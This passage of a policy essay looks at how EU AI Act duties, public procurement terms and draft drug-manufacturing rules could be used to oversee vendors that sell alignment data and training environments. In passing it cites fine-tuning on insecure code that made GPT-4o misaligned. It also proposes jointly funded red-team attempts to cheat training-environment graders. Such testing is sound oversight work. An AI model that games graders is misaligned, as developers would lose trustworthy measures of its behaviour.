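These duties apply only when the finished system is high-risk. Schnurr wants to keep it that way and warns against extending them to everyone who sells AI inputs. Companies that sell such inputs, including Microsoft, supported or contributed to the project behind Schnurr's paper, but the concern is reasonable. A firm that sells spelling exercises to a hundred developers shouldn't have to meet medical standards because one of those developers makes a triage system. However, the limit also lets a vendor shape the behaviour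 of a general-purpose assistant used by millions without needing a written agreement under Article 25(4).

Vendors also face weaker penalties. Under the text adopted in 2024, providers, importers, distributors and deployers that break their main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A supplier's breach of Article 25(4) is not listed, so any penalty for it would depend on national law.

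Most of this is not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it took effect on 27 July and gives companies more time to meet the high-risk requirements, the first of which had been due in August. The table takes the new dates from *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, and the dates for general-purpose models from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

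| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can demand information about those models, gain access to them and order recalls |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage of patients |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products under the laws listed in Annex I |

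Fernhill's symptom service might fall under either of the last two dates, depending on whether regulators treat it as emergency triage or as a medical device. Either way, Fernhill has at least a year before the law requires a written agreement with Quillon.

A company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model can also become the legal provider of the modified version. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. Suppose Fernhill's base model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, so the original run took about 9 × 10^23 calculations and the limit is 3 × 10^23. Quillon's 188 updates, each with 100 pairs at 1,000 tokens per pair, take about 1.1 × 10^18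 calculations, or about 1/270,000 of the limit.

The limit spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but the amount of computing used doesn't reliably show how much a model's behaviour has changed. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code made GPT-4o misaligned, and that would also have used far less computing than the limit. Almost any alignment vendor could transform a model's behaviour without anyone being counted as its new provider.

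### What public buyers can demand

Governments can also set terms as customers, without waiting until 2027. The European Commission's model clauses for buying high-risk AI are still unfinished, and public bodies use them at their own risk. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, which discussed an earlier version, Sanchez-Graells argued that trustworthy AI would take much more than model clauses. The right to receive a supplier's test results is of little use to an authority that can't judge them.

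British public contracts for ordinary computer services already contain stronger audit rights. Sell2Wales' *Schedule 28 (ICT Services)* (2025) requires a supplier to let any auditor onto its premises to inspect its systems and quality plans and to review design and development records, including those on testing. If a government bought a chatbot on these terms, its auditor could ask the developer for the training record, although the schedule was not written for AI.

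The auditor might still not reach the people who rated the answers, because governments buy from AI developers, which in turn buy from firms such as Mercor. A public buyer would need a clause requiring the developer to demand the same access from its own vendors.

### Where drug rules would reach an AI supplier

European medicines regulators are writing rules for AI in drug factories, and these rules would give some AI suppliers obligations much like a contract manufacturer's. Suppose a factory buys a camera system that rejects chipped tablets. Under PIC/S's draft Annex 22, the system would have to do at least as well as the process it replaces, so the factory would first have to measure how many chipped tablets its human inspectors catch. An expert in the process would set the pass mark before testing, perhaps with separate marks for each tablet shape.

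During the test, the system would record which parts of each picture led to a rejection. If it was reacting to a shadow, the factory could turn the system down despite its high score. The system could also mark uncertain cases as "undecided". Once it was in use, staff would watch for changes that might cause errors, such as new lighting.

The terms for suppliers come from a companion draft, PIC/S's *Annex 11*, which covers all computer systems in drug manufacturing. A manufacturer that relies on a supplier to test or run such a system stays fully responsible for it. Depending on the risk, the manufacturer must audit the supplier or assess it thoroughly. The contract with a service provider that tests or runs the system must cover audit conditions, incident reporting, the provider's help during regulatory inspections, the manufacturer's chance to test each new version before release, and how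 the manufacturer will keep control of its data if the relationship ends. The manufacturer must also be able to explain the supplier's documents from its own site.

Regulators would enforce these rules against the drug maker. But an AI company that refused an audit, or changed its model without notice, would have trouble selling to drug makers for critical work.

The rules have taken longer than planned. Regulators consulted on both drafts between July and October 2025. Annex 22 drew about 1,300 comments, and the final text was expected by the end of the year, according to notes from a February meeting at the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026). It was still a draft on 4 November (Pharmaceutical Online, *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*).

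In that article, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a fault in an AI tool that a drug company had built to propose how serious each deviation was. The company's quality staff approved every proposal, one at a time, without noticing the fault. Months later, a review found that the tool had never rated a deviation from one site above medium. The tool had learned from a factory that made sterile drugs, and it looked for words such as "sterile", but this site did packaging. Some of the deviations should have been rated high. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

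The most disputed part of Annex 22 is its ban on large language models in critical uses, where the draft allows only models that always give the same output for the same input. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) tested commercial models for this consistency. Suzuki wrote 70 requests, each asking whether a medical device's documents met a given requirement, and sent each one unchanged to 14 commercial services five times a day on two days. Every service changed the text of at least one answer, and 12 changed at least one verdict, for example from "Satisfied" to "Not satisfied". An open model on Suzuki's own machine gave exactly the same answer each time a request was repeated, across all 700 runs.

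The difference came from how the model was run. When Suzuki turned off a setting that stops simultaneous requests from affecting one another, the open model's answers began to vary too. Keeping the setting on made a busy run take 18% longer. One commercial model also varied much more through its developer's own service than through Amazon's, so a quality record that gives only a model's name doesn't identify what the company tested. A repeatable model can still be wrong every time, but repeatability lets a buyer tell whether a change in the answers came from a change in the model.

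Drug companies have asked regulators to allow language models in critical work if there are strong safeguards, and the agency is considering it. The page for its summer workshop, *Good Manufacturing Practice*, lists questions for experts, including how manufacturers can preserve supplier qualification, visibility of changes and independent audits when the AI runs in another company's cloud. Regulators have supervised contractors for decades, but they evidently don't consider that question settled.

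Another gap concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and use other software. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, compared Annex 22 with other rules and standards for drugs and AI. The documents broadly agreed on supplier oversight, change control and the need for records that an auditor can follow. None set minimum requirements for limiting what an agent may do on its own, or for reconstructing the steps it took. Several members of the team work for AstraZeneca, NVIDIA and IQVIA, which have an interest in wider use of agents. Even so, an alignment buyer that copied Annex 22 would have the same gap, and it would matter because a training environment is largely where a model learns which steps to take.

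### Could rival buyers share an audit?

Even if a law backed them, thorough checks would be expensive, and the cost would fall hardest on small vendors. Suppose ten buyers each audit Quillon once a year, and each audit takes $40,000 of Quillon's staff time. If Quillon's annual revenue is $5 million, the audits cost it 8% of that. The same $400,000 would be less than 0.1% of what Mercor took in during the first half of 2026. The rules could therefore leave fewer vendors in the market, and a buyer with no alternative vendor would struggle to enforce them.

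Drug companies and their suppliers founded Rx-360, a non-profit consortium, in 2009 after the heparin contamination, partly to deal with repeated audits. Several companies that use the same supplier can sponsor one audit together, or a company can buy an existing audit report. The supplier answers the questions once, and each company pays a fraction of the cost. If Quillon's ten customers shared one deeper audit that took $60,000 of Quillon's staff time, its cost would fall from 8% of revenue to 1.2%.

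Sharing would also give buyers more power. A vendor that supplies most of the leading developers can refuse to let one of them audit its training systems, but it would find it harder to refuse them all at once.

But when buyers share one audit, a mistake in it affects them all. If each auditor misses a given fault half the time, ten independent auditors would all miss it only about once in a thousand times (0.5^10). Real audits are less independent, since auditors tend to ask similar questions. Still, the buyers could spend some of the money they save on a second team that repeats part of the work. They should also choose the auditors themselves, so that the vendor has no leverage over the auditors.

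Secrecy is more of a problem in AI than in drugs. Two drug companies seldom have much reason to hide that they buy the same sugar for their tablets, but a list of the environments a developer has bought can reveal what its next model will do. The auditor would have to keep the customers' names from one another and report only on what they have in common. Competition law also bars rivals that share information about a supplier from agreeing on prices or a joint boycott, so each would have to read the report and decide alone.

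The report could also be out of date before anyone reads it. A drug factory may make the same tablet in the same way for years, but an alignment vendor can finish a project in three weeks and staff the next one with different people. An audit in March provides little information about raters who join in June. A shared audit also would not have caught the rule about leaving users calm, which Fernhill's own clinicians helped write for Fernhill's project alone.

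Training environments are much better suited to sharing. Every customer that buys version 4 of a spreadsheet environment gets the same files and can confirm this by comparing hashes. Glycerin buyers can't do this with barrels. One team could try to cheat the grader, share its findings with all the customers, and try again when a stronger model comes out. If this cost $50,000 and ten developers split the bill, each would pay $5,000, about a quarter of the typical price of one replica website. No developer would have to reveal its prompts, its scores or what it was training.
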